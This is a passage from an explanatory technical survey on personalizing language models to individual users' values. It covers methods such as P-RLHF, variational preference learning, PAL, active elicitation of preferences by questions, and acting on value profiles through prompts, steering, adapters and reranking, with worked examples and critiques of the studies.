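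The probability that the user's next choice will be A rises more slowly than the probability that the user is type 1. After one choice of A it is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79, and after two it is 0.87. It can never exceed 0.88, the rate at which type 1 users pick A. The starting odds matter too. If only one user in twenty were type 1, a single choice of A would raise the probability that the user is type 1 to just 0.28, and a second would raise it to 0.74.

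The rule can only divide probability among the types it starts with. A man who wants candour about his novel but comfort about his cough fits neither type. After two choices about the novel, the system will assign a 98 per cent probability to type 1 and wrongly predict that he wants candour about his cough. In practice, developers don't know the types, so they have to use the same data to learn both how people differ and where each person falls.

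### An embedding for each known user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, do this by keeping a table with one embedding for each user. Their method, P-RLHF, writes the embedding of user i as

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ

where e₀ is common to everyone and oᵢ is that person's own offset. In a second version, each embedding is a weighted combination of a few shared vectors, which leaves less to learn about each person. The program places the embedding in front of the request, along with anything the user has said about himself in words.

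Training applies the direct preference optimization formula twice. Write m(u) for the reward lead of the preferred answer A over the rejected answer B, which the program calculates as POPI does, but with the embedding of user u in place of the written summary. The objective is to minimize

loss = −α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(0))

The first term fits the choice with the user's own embedding. The second fits the same choice with the generic embedding e₀, as if the user were unknown, and α sets the balance between the two terms. For the two novelists, the first term can fit a lead of 2 for user 1 and −2 for user 2, while the second gives a lead of zero, as the pooled reward model did. Unlike Persona-Plug, P-RLHF trains the language model together with the embeddings.

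A new user who provides no information gets e₀, and therefore a non-personalized model. They can describe themselves in words, but learning an embedding for them requires a set of their choices and further training.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as the correct result. Mathematically it is, because if someone always picks the shorter text, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best with an infinite difference in score, and the shortest possible text ranks highest. But a person who picks the shorter of two summaries presumably still wants a summary. None of the choices included an empty summary, so the model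 was extrapolating.

Li and colleagues also used PRISM, the dataset of people's choices among chatbot answers. The best version of P-RLHF won 66 per cent of comparisons against a model that had only the users' descriptions of themselves. The evidence is thin because there were only 76 comparisons from 20 users, GPT-4o judged them, and ties counted as wins for both sides. A version that used embeddings but no text about the user won 51 per cent on those 20 users and 65 per cent on a larger sample of 70.

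### A distribution instead of a point

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes it easier to add new users. It trains an encoder that reads a set of one person's choices and produces a probability distribution q over a latent variable z, a quantity that nobody observes but that helps to explain the choices. The reward model then scores an answer as r(x, y, z). For a model of this kind, the standard training objective, which the program tries to make as large as possible, is

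objective = E_q[ Σ log σ( r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z) ) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first part is the expected log-probability of the person's choices when z is drawn from q. The second part is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from p, the distribution assumed before seeing any choices.

The example of the novelists shows why the penalty is there. Suppose z is the user's type, both types are equally likely at first, and the encoder has seen the user choose A once.

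| Encoder's probability for type 1 | Expected log-probability of the choice | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.127 | 0.000 | −1.127 |
| 0.88 | −0.365 | 0.328 | −0.693 |
| 1.00 | −0.127 | 0.693 | −0.820 |

The encoder scores best when it outputs 0.88, the probability given by Bayes' rule. It scores badly if it ignores the choice or treats it as proof. In a real system, z is a list of continuous numbers, and the encoder only approximates the ideal update.

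A new user has to supply a few choices, and the encoder infers z from them without further training. The width of the distribution q also indicates how uncertain this estimate is, which a single embedding can't show.

### Ideal points and mixtures

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, a different team from the one behind POPI, represent what a person wants as a location. Each answer is a point in a space, each user has an ideal point, and the user tends to choose whichever answer is nearer to it:

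P(A over B) = h( d(B)² − d(A)² )

Here d is the distance from the user's ideal point to the answer, and h is a function, such as the sigmoid, that turns the difference into a probability.

In a one-dimensional example, a line runs from comfort to candour, with answer B at −1 and answer A at +1. If user 1's ideal point is 0.5, his squared distance is 2.25 to B and 0.25 to A. The difference is 2, so the probability that he prefers A is again σ(2) ≈ 0.88. User 2's ideal point is −0.5, which reverses the preference. A brutally candid answer at +3 would be at a squared distance of 6.25 from user 1, farther than B, so he would prefer the comforting answer. An ideal point can therefore represent someone who wants a certain amount of candour but no more, whereas the simulated readers who always preferred shorter summaries had no such limit.

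PAL learns the space from data, along with a small number K of prototype points that all users share. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. If the prototypes are at 0.5 and −0.5, a user with three quarters of her weight on the first has an ideal point of 0.25 and picks A 73 per cent of the time. During training, PAL adjusts the space, the prototypes and everyone's weights to minimize the total error in predicting the recorded choices. For a new user, it keeps the space and prototypes unchanged and fits only her K weights, so it needs only a few of her choices.

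Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model with a linear space and randomly drawn pairs of answers. When there are enough users to learn the shared parts, the number of choices needed from each known user grows with K rather than with the dimension of the space, which is usually far larger. For new users, the personal part of the error bound is proportional to √(K/m), where m is the number of choices, so halving that part takes four times as many choices.

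PAL was also tested on the Reddit data with simulated preferences for length. It predicted the choices of known users with 92.8 per cent accuracy and those of new users with 91.6 per cent, after ten choices from each new user. P-RLHF reached 91.0 per cent for known users and 55.3 per cent for new ones. The comparison on new users is uneven because P-RLHF uses a generic embedding for them and learns nothing from their choices. The task was also easy, since each user always preferred either long or short summaries, and ten choices are plenty to tell which.

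Real data gave less support to personalization. Even with a single prototype, which treats everyone alike, PAL beat the earlier models on a large set of human choices between generated images. Chen and colleagues suspect that datasets like this contain little disagreement, partly because their creators give annotators strict rules for judging. They also point out that PAL can't represent anyone outside the range of its prototypes. If a user's true ideal point were 2, the system in the example could place her no higher than 0.5.

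### Why the other users have to differ

These methods learn how answers vary from everybody's choices, so what they can learn about one person depends on who else is in the data. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out a condition for this to go well. In his model, the reward that user i gets from answer y is

r(x, y, i) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

where φ is a list of features that the system learns from all users and λᵢ is the weight user i gives to each feature. Kang measures failure by regret, the reward users lose when the system ranks the wrong answer first.

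He requires the users' weights to span every direction in feature space in which an error could change which answer is best. As a rough example, suppose candour and technical detail both matter, but every user weights them in the same proportion. Their choices show how much people like the combination but give no separate information about either feature. Adding a thousand more such users wouldn't help, but adding a few who want candour without detail would.

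If the condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When the system learns from a fixed set of recorded choices, the number of choices needed to reduce the regret to ε grows only as log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction takes about the same number of additional choices. If the condition fails, the total regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

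The result is about how fast individual preferences can be learned. A lack of diversity doesn't make them impossible to learn, because logarithmic regret still accumulates more and more slowly. Kang also assumes a finite set of identified users with stable weights, choices that follow the Bradley–Terry rule or its extension to more than two answers, and a best answer that beats every alternative by some minimum margin. The last assumption fails for someone who finds two answers about equally good. The theorem describes learning across all users and doesn't give how many choices a new user must make. As Kang notes, experimental results are mixed, and some studies have found that models without personalization do just as well.

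### Looking for readable axes

If each number in a user's vector stood for something like candour or humour, people could read the vector like scores on a questionnaire. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to find directions with such meanings in ordinary comparison data. For 550,000 pairs of answers, they use a language model to turn each answer into a list of features, then subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction acts as a small reward model that scores an answer by how far its features lie along that direction.

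A new user supplies a small set of choices. Without further training, each direction k gets a weight proportional to e^(−Lₖ), where Lₖ is the average loss from predicting those choices with direction k alone.

To find out what the directions mean, Luo and colleagues tested the first hundred on examples that other researchers had labelled by attribute. With one base model, direction 9 was right on 96 per cent of the humour examples, compared with 69 per cent for a conventional reward model. The same direction tied for best on user-friendliness, and direction 12 was best on storytelling and linguistic creativity. With another base model, the best directions for humour were 7 and 37.

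Choosing the best of a hundred directions inflates these scores, but not by enough to explain them. If all hundred guessed at random on 80 examples, the best would score about 64 per cent. A larger problem is that a direction with two names has no clear meaning, and the name applies to only one base model. The weights can also leave a good direction with little influence on the combined score. Suppose one direction gives each of user 1's choices a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13, and the other 99 do no better than chance, for a loss of 0.69. The formula gives the good direction only 1.8 times the weight of each of the others, or less than 2 per cent of the total, so a profile listing "candour" would describe only a small part of the combined score.

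Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, learned a vector for each person and then looked for meaning in the vectors. Their method gives each person in the training data a vector of 128 numbers and adjusts it until a frozen language model, given the vector, assigns a high probability to that person's posts. A second part of the loss requires the person's own vector to explain the posts better than somebody else's does. For a new person, an encoder predicts a vector from their posts (8 to 64 per person in the experiments). The system can then refine the vector on the same posts in about 30 seconds.

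Cho and Cheong gave the model vectors for people it hadn't trained on and had it answer interview questions as each person, such as what they would do in the first ten minutes of a party where they knew only one person. A separate program, trained on human posts, then inferred each person's Myers–Briggs type from the answers. Cho and Cheong scored these inferences by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. Personality Latents reached 0.782, compared with 0.655 for stating predicted traits in the prompt and 0.632 for Cho and Cheong's own reimplementation of Persona-Plug. The labels were forum users' self-reported types. Every method gave only a weak signal for the Big Five traits, which have better support in psychology.

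For each of the four Myers–Briggs axes, a simple classifier found a direction in the vectors that predicted it, with AUCs from 0.644 to 0.741. However, none of the ten directions in which people's vectors varied most correlated significantly with any axis, so principal component analysis would have missed these traits. The largest differences between people's vectors may instead reflect topic or style. A classifier can only find directions for traits that someone has already labelled. To find one for honesty, a developer would need to know how much each person in a sample values honesty, which personality labels don't provide.

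### What the numbers gain and what they hide

Vectors are compact. In the best cases reported in *User-LLM* (2024), supplying user embeddings instead of text made a model 78 times faster and improved its performance by 16 per cent. Vectors can also record matters of degree, which written summaries tend to lose. For example, weights of 0.75 on one prototype and 0.25 on another can indicate how often to expect a person to prefer candour.

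The individual numbers, however, usually have no fixed meaning. Suppose user 1's weights are (2, 0) and the features of answer A exceed those of B by (1, 0). The difference in reward is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. If we rotate every vector by 90 degrees, the weights become (0, 2), the difference in features becomes (0, 1), and the difference in reward is still 2. The numbers change but the predictions don't, so we can't tell from the data what the first number means. Principal component analysis picks one set of axes, but it does so by how much the data vary along them, not by whether people would recognize what they represent.

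A person's vector also depends on the model used to learn it. Cho and Cheong trained a new adapter so that a Llama model could use vectors learned with a Qwen model. The AUC for Myers–Briggs types was 0.592, compared with 0.492 when Llama received the wrong person's vector. Llama could use some of the information in the vectors, but much less than Qwen could.

A user's vector may also push the answer away from what he explicitly asked for. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) addresses this with a personal prefix that developers can balance against an explicit style instruction, though the user can see only the instruction.

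An estimate takes longer to correct as evidence builds up. If user 1 picks A ten times and then decides that he wants comfort, a system that follows Bayes' rule needs ten choices of B to get back to even odds, unless its developers have made old choices count for less.

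## Learning values by asking questions

A longer history of choices doesn't always show what a person values. If the candid answers that user 1 picked were also always the shorter ones, even fifty choices can't show whether user 1 picked them for honesty or brevity. Xie and colleagues point out that the same person may want a different style of answer at a different time, so evidence from one setting may not apply in another.

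A system can get evidence it lacks about a user's values by asking questions. It could ask user 1 to choose between a candid answer and a comforting one of equal length, or ask how he would like a doctor to give him bad news. Researchers call this elicitation. Most people will tolerate only a few questions, so the system has to choose them well.

### What a question is worth

One way to compare questions is by expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the system's uncertainty about the user. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

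H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the user belongs to type i. With two equally likely types the entropy is 1 bit, and once the system is certain of the type it is 0. The expected information gain of a question is

gain = H(before) − Σₐ P(a) H(after a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers, P(a) is the probability of getting answer a, and H(after a) is the entropy that would remain.

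In the earlier example of the two types of novelist, both types are equally likely at the start. If the system asks the user to choose between the candid answer A and the comforting answer B, either choice raises the probability of one type to 0.88. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53, so the question yields about 0.47 bits of information. If the system instead asks whether he would like the answer to be free of spelling mistakes, both types will say yes, so the odds stay even and the question yields no information.

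Each similar question is expected to yield less information than the last. If the user picks A, asking him to choose between a similar pair has an expected gain of 0.21 bits. If he picks A again, the expected gain from a third pair is only 0.04 bits. Stopping there could be a mistake, because a question about his cough might show that he belongs to neither type. But the system would also estimate that question's gain at only 0.04 bits, so it probably wouldn't ask it.

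Information gain also doesn't measure whether the information is useful. Someone converting miles to kilometres should get the same answer whichever type he is, so asking him about candour would only waste his time. VISTA, a method covered in the next section, applies a selection step to survey questions.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, present a method called AMPLe that picks each comparison in the light of the user's earlier choices. It represents a person by a list of weights on named attributes, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The weights are at least zero and add up to 1. Existing reward models score each answer on each attribute, and the person's overall score for an answer is the weighted sum. Oh and colleagues model the choice between two answers with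 the familiar sigmoid:

P(A over B) = σ( β* Σᵢ wᵢ [rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)] )

Here wᵢ is the person's weight on attribute i, rᵢ is an answer's score on it, and β* measures how reliably the person picks the answer that suits them better.

AMPLe begins by treating every possible set of weights as equally likely. After each choice, it multiplies the probability of every set that predicted the choice by 1 − γ and the probability of every set that predicted the opposite by γ, a number below one half. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Because γ is above zero, one careless choice can't permanently rule out the correct set of weights.

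Suppose the only attributes are candour, with weight w, and comfort, with weight 1 − w. In the first pair, answer A gains one point of candour over B and loses one point of comfort, so users with w above 0.5 should prefer it. If the user picks A and γ is 0.2, the upper half of the range now holds 80 per cent of the probability. The next question should again split the probability evenly, which now means dividing the range at w = 0.69. AMPLe would therefore look for a pair in which the more candid answer loses about 2.2 points of comfort for each point of candour it gains. The method resembles a binary search, except that each answer makes the rejected half less likely instead of eliminating it.

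If people make mistakes at the same rate on every question, an even split also gives the highest expected information gain. In practice, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, people make more mistakes when the two answers are nearly alike. AMPLe's rule doesn't account for how different the answers are, so it could pick a nearly identical pair that splits the possibilities evenly in theory but that a person would choose between at random.

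The update differs from the standard Bayesian update, which uses the sigmoid itself. Oh and colleagues show that the standard update can push the estimate towards giving one attribute all the weight, and that with random questions the estimate may never reach the true weights. In their tests, answers based on AMPLe's estimates won 76 per cent of comparisons against answers from a version that asked random questions, and 84 per cent against answers from a version that chose questions the same way but used the standard update.

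All these tests used simulated users with known weights, so the results show that the search works when people behave as the formula assumes. With four attributes, AMPLe needed about 20 comparisons to settle on the weights of a perfectly consistent user and about 40 for a less consistent one. That is a lot of comparisons for someone who wants help with a letter. Developers also have to name the attributes in advance, so if user 1 cares about having his work taken seriously and no attribute captures that, more comparisons won't reveal it.

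### Asking people to explain themselves

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) let users supply the attributes. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, starts from a value the user names and tries to identify what the user means by it.

The first study was about respect and used a simple computer simulation of an orchard. Four characters each own a quarter of a six-by-six grid containing apples and garbage. One of them, the blue character, earns a reward for each apple it picks. The participant judges whether the blue character's behaviour is respectful.

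The system first collects more than 1,000 short recordings of the character's behaviour, turns each one into numbers and groups similar recordings into clusters. It then shows the user the recording nearest the centre of each cluster, so that a handful of examples covers very different kinds of behaviour. The user explains in one to three sentences whether the character is acting respectfully.

A language model then guesses which features the user relied on and suggests others. For example, it might write that the user seems to care whether the character stays in its own orchard, and ask whether picking up garbage or stealing apples also matters. The user replies, and can explain the first examples again if they have changed their mind.

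Next, the system looks for the recording it is least sure about. It asks the language model to classify new recordings using the conversation so far and computes

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.52 and 0.48 give 0.96. The user explains the most uncertain case, and the explanation is added to the record.

The finished reward model is a language model with a prompt that describes the simulation and includes the user's conversation. Given a new recording, it returns 1 for respectful or 0 for disrespectful. The prompt keeps the user's values in the user's own words, so it can include a rule such as "entering someone's orchard is fine if they entered yours first", which would be hard to express as a weight on a fixed attribute.

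Blair and colleagues tested the system with 21 people at the University of Waterloo. A second study, with nine people, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, with different victims in each case. After the dialogue, every participant labelled 50 scenarios, and Blair and colleagues used 20 for testing. They compared the system with a baseline in which the language model read the user's explanations but not the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 of the labels.

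| Method | Respect: balanced accuracy (%) | Driving dilemmas: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68 | 65 |
| Explanations without reflection | 59 | 53 |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59 | 79 |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48 | 77 |

Balanced accuracy averages the scores on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing gives 50 per cent. When judging respect, the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, because the participants disagreed about what respect means. They used 12 different features between them. One person cared only about whether the character stayed in its own quarter, three people used seven features each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. People agreed more in the driving dilemmas, and a network trained on their pooled labels did well.

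The dialogue took people longer than labelling, although it used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, which Blair and colleagues present as a saving. In the first study, on respect, the dialogue took 16 minutes on average. Labelling all 50 scenarios took about 14, so 30 labels would have taken roughly eight. The dialogue produced a model nine points more accurate than a network trained on the same person's labels. In the second study, on driving, the dialogue took over 18 minutes. Labelling all 50 scenarios took about 12, so 30 labels would have taken roughly seven, and the dialogue's model was 14 points less accurate than the network. The network did have the advantage of receiving each dilemma as a list of relevant features, and one that had to work from images reached only 67 per cent.

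It's also unclear how much of the lead over the baseline comes from reflection. According to the 2024 paper, the baseline contained only what users wrote before the reflective step, so it lacked both the reflection and the later example. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports the same accuracy figures but says the baseline included examples chosen for uncertainty, which would make the comparison fairer.

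### Learning during ordinary conversation

Fifteen minutes of questions may be reasonable when setting up a household robot, but few people would accept that before asking a chatbot about dinner. In *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction*, Wu, Fung and colleagues (2024) train a model to infer a person's preferences implicitly during the conversation.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 330 profiles (with details such as occupation and interests) and 71 personalities, which they combined into 3,310 personas. One language model plays a persona in a conversation. At each turn, a second model lists what the conversation has revealed about the persona so far, a third writes a reply tailored to those details, and a fourth replies without any information about the persona. The tailored reply counts as preferred and the other as rejected. The program then picks one of the two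 at random to continue the conversation, for up to ten turns.

In one of their examples, the user mentions the weather in Los Angeles, a painting she has just finished and her daughter. In the reply suited to her, the assistant congratulates her, recommends an art exhibition and asks how old her daughter is. After learning that the girl is 13, it mentions a possible student discount.

Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate the preferred replies and then applied direct preference optimization to the pairs. They tested the models on 100 new personas. GPT-4o played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the persona. Training raised the ratings by 32 per cent on average.

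The same model simulated the users, wrote the training replies and judged the results, so it is hard to say how much real people would notice the difference. The simulated users were also unusually forthcoming, because they were instructed to choose topics that fitted their profile and to let their personality show. The training rewards replies that suit what the user has already revealed, but not questions whose answers only become useful a few turns later, so a model may learn to use hints without learning to ask for missing information. Most of what it learns is also facts and tastes rather than values. For example, knowing that a woman paints and has a daughter doesn't reveal whether she would want a frank opinion of her paintings.

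### How well chatbots find out what users want

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests the skill that this training leaves out. In its benchmark, a simulated user has hidden preferences and reveals them only when asked. The assistant asks one question per turn and then attempts the task. The conversation ends in success if a judge finds that the result satisfies every hidden preference.

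In the first of three tasks, the assistant plays 20 Questions, guessing an object from yes-or-no answers. In the second, it answers a practical question, such as where to eat in Mumbai, for a user with one to three hidden preferences. In the third, it summarizes a text for a user with two or three preferences about what to emphasize. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across topics and models. A failed conversation counts as the maximum number of turns, 20 for the game and ten for the other tasks.

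| Task | Success rate (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, topic known | 62–95 | 6.6–13.1 |
| 20 Questions, topic unknown | 7–97 | 8.3–19.7 |
| Answering a question, one preference | 53–100 | 1.8–6.7 |
| Answering a question, three preferences | 17–93 | 2.3–9.1 |
| Summarizing, two preferences | 53–93 | 2.7–6.6 |
| Summarizing, three preferences | 44–93 | 3.0–7.5 |

With three hidden preferences, the four assistants succeeded 87 to 93 per cent of the time on medical questions but only 17 to 50 per cent on shopping. This is probably because the facts that matter in a medical case are fairly standard, whereas a shopper might care about almost anything.

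The order of the questions mattered too. The user visiting Mumbai avoided spicy food. GPT-4o mini's questions moved from cuisine to type of restaurant, and the third was about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B's questions covered regions of India, dishes from the region the user had named, and festivals, and only the fifth was about diet. Each one followed naturally from the previous answer, but together they explored a narrow subject before the more basic one of diet.

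The assistant often found a preference but failed to follow it fully. The most common errors in the second task were neglecting a preference later in the conversation and applying it only in part. In such cases, asking can even leave the user worse off, since she has spent time answering and may reasonably assume that the assistant will act on her reply.

Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried a version of the summarizing task in which the assistant showed a draft each turn and the user could comment on it instead of answering the question. When the documents were patents and the user had three preferences, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 64 to 100 per cent, and the average number of turns fell from 6.5 to 4.6. The researchers consider users this engaged unrealistic. But many people find it easier to criticize a draft than to answer questions about what they want, and a chatbot produces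 drafts anyway.

The assistants were all small models from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. GPT-4o was the judge, and when Tsaknakis and colleagues had three other models check its work on the second task, they found that it had followed its instructions in only 74 per cent of conversations. The hidden preferences were also narrow. A person who avoids spicy food knows it and can say so in a sentence, but someone deciding how honest she wants feedback on her novel to be may not find her preference so easy to identify or state.

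### Leading questions and inconsistent answers

The wording of a question can make the answer weak evidence of a user's values. Suppose a chatbot asks the novelists, "You'd want me to be honest, wouldn't you?" Perhaps 95 per cent of type 1 users say yes, and so do 85 per cent of type 2 users, because it is awkward to say no. The expected information gain is only 0.02 bits, and a yes should raise the probability of type 1 from 50 to 53 per cent. A system that treated the yes like a choice of answer A would raise it to 88 per cent. It would then give user 2 the harsh reply she can't use, and her yes would seem to justify it.

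Asking people to choose between two specific replies to the same message avoids some of this, because they have to give up some honesty to get more kindness, or the reverse.

People's answers may also differ from their behaviour. User 1 might ask for blunt criticism and then, over the next month, pick the gentler of two replies eight times out of ten. He may still want the assistant to be blunt, even if he finds that hard to live up to and likes the gentler replies in the moment. A system that trusts only his behaviour would conclude that he didn't mean what he said. Neither his request nor his choices are obviously the better guide, so the system should point out the mismatch and let him decide. An embedding learned only from his choices would not reveal the mismatch.

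### Values that form during the questioning

All the calculations so far assume that the user already has a settled value for the system to discover. Blair and colleagues (2025) doubt this, citing psychological research indicating that people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences instead of recalling existing ones. Few of their participants can have had a view on whether a simulated apple picker should tidy up a neighbour's orchard. If they are asked to label examples straight away, their labels will reflect a first reaction, which may change by the tenth example.

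On this view, reflection improves the evidence of a person's values. Someone who has considered several cases and possible criteria can give an answer that she will still accept next week, so a system that learns from it is less likely to hold her to a passing impulse. The interviews offer some support, since several participants began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying within one's own boundaries, and refined it when an example didn't fit. People also refine their opinions when they talk a decision over with a friend, and we still consider those opinions their own.

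However, the language model had also suggested what to think about. Some participants told Blair and colleagues that its suggestions had led them to consider respect in ways they hadn't before. If the model had listed efficiency and fairness instead of garbage and stolen apples, they might have settled on a different definition and felt just as sure of it. A widely used chatbot could give the same few suggestions to millions of people, far more than a friend could influence. A company could also choose suggestions that serve its own interests, which is an example of the deliberate influence on preferences discussed later.

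The design of the studies makes it hard to separate this problem from the benefit. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so the scores measure agreement with their values after the system had made its suggestions. According to the 2024 account, the baseline had only the explanations they gave beforehand. If the dialogue changed someone's definition of respect, the baseline would lose accuracy even if it had captured the earlier definition perfectly. This can hardly explain the whole difference, because the dialogue had a similar lead in the driving study, where only one of the nine participants revised their first explanations, compared with seven of the 21 in the study on respect. But the driving study is small, and the uncertainty range for its 12-point lead is 4 to 27 points.

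Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups different lists of suggestions, or none, and asks everyone to label the same scenarios before the dialogue, just after it and a month later. If the groups' definitions diverged and still differed a month later, the suggestions would be shaping people's values. If the definitions were much the same with any list or none, the dialogue would mostly be helping people express what they already thought. In the meantime, a written profile could at least mark which criteria the user raised and which ones came from a list, so that the user knows which to check first.

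## Making the model's answers follow the inferred values

Suppose a system has correctly recorded that user 1 "wants an honest assessment of his work even when it hurts". Developers still have to make the language model use this record when it answers him. They can put the record in the prompt, alter the model's internal activity while it writes, add extra trained parameters, or have the model write several answers and choose the one that suits him best.

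### Four ways to act on a profile

Putting the sentence about user 1 in the prompt works with any chatbot, even one whose parameters are secret. But the model has to process the profile again with every request, and the profile may have little effect on its answers.

Activation steering changes a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. To find a direction for candour, developers run the model on pairs of texts, one candid and one not, and compare the activations. The differences give a steering vector v. While the model writes an answer, a program adds this vector at one or more layers:

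h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. For example, suppose h is (1.0, 0.2) and v is (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The activation's position along the direction is h · v = 0.44. With α = 1, h′ is (1.6, −0.6) and the position is 1.44, one unit further along. If the direction captures candor well, the later layers turn this into a more candid answer. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

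An adapter is a small set of trained parameters attached to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. In LoRA, the type mentioned earlier, a layer multiplies its input by W + BA instead of its original matrix W, where B and A are narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Training one adapter for each value and sharing it among all the users who hold that value takes much less data and computing time than training one for each user.

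Reranking does not change the model. The model writes, say, 16 answers, a reward model scores each one for this user, and the program returns the one with the highest score. This multiplies the compute used for writing by 16, and reranking can only choose among answers the model already tends to give. If one answer in 20 is candid, a batch of 16 contains at least one candid answer 56 per cent of the time.

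| Method | Stored for each user | Extra work for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description or past answers | Reading the text again |
| Activation steering | A choice of shared vectors, or one personal vector | An addition at each chosen layer |
| Adapter | A choice of shared adapters, or a personal one | Little, once loaded |
| Reranking | Whatever the reward model needs, such as a user embedding | Writing and scoring several answers |

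### Selecting the values that matter for a request

Much of a person's profile is irrelevant to any particular request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether a model does better when given only the relevant values. They used a later version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values, which divides benevolence, for example, into caring and dependability. Their profiles came from 959 people in a nationally representative US sample who completed a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. From these they chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, with each of the 19 values ranked first in eight of them.

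For each request, a language model rates the relevance r of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this by u, the amount by which the user ranks the value above or below their own average:

s = u × r

The two highest-scoring values become the targets. In one scenario, the user has been offered a funded six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors. Three older neighbours rely on the user for medicine deliveries, and a sister with newborn twins relies on the user for the late-evening feed. The table uses invented numbers that fit the example profile.

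| Value | Importance u | Relevance r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Self-direction | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Dependability | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Control of resources | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Caring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The targets are achievement and self-direction, as in the experiment. Without personalization, the model recommended staying at home, but every version that had the user's values favoured the residency.

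If no value is relevant, the model answers as usual. But the formula gives irrelevant values a score of zero and relevant values that the user ranks below average a negative score. Taken literally, the rule would pick irrelevant values for a user who ranks every relevant value below average.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh put the two targets and their definitions in the prompt. They also listed up to two relevant values that the user ranks below average and instructed the model to prioritize the targets. For activation steering, they computed one vector for each value. They also trained one LoRA adapter for each value by direct preference optimization, on about 137 pairs of answers. Since all users share these vectors and adapters, adding a user requires only a questionnaire.

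### Why selection beat the whole profile

Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas for the study, each with a conflict between two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle. The study used most of them to build the vectors and adapters, leaving 132 for the final test. With 152 profiles, this gave 20,064 answers per personalization method. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh calculated the rank correlation (maximum 1) between these ratings and the user's priorities, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma. GPT-4o separately rated the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

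| Method | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B | Logic, Llama-3.1-8B | Correlation, Qwen3-8B | Logic, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 |
| Demographics in prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 4.01 |
| Whole value profile in prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 2.90 |
| Selected values in prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 |
| Steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 |
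| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 |
| Steering and selected values | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 |
| Adapters and selected values | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 |

Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made almost no difference. Selected values worked better than the whole profile on both models and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.354 against 0.214). Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to focusing on relevant values and contrasting high and low priorities.

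One check suggests that most of the improvement came from telling the model which relevant values to sacrifice, as well as which to favour. Removing the low-priority values from the prompt lowered the correlation on Llama to 0.295, about the same as with the whole profile. Telling the model only which two values to favour was therefore no better than giving it all 19. A model told only that user 1 values honesty can still obscure its verdict on his novel with reassurance, but it is less free to do so when told to put honesty before comfort. The test also favours selection somewhat, because the same relevance ratings determine which values go into the prompt and which count towards the score.

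Changing the model's internals helped less when the model already followed the prompt well. On Qwen, adding adapters to the selected values raised the correlation from 0.541 to 0.593. Adding steering barely changed the correlation and made the logic much worse, although Poole and Jahanbakhsh had tuned the steering less carefully for Qwen than for Llama.

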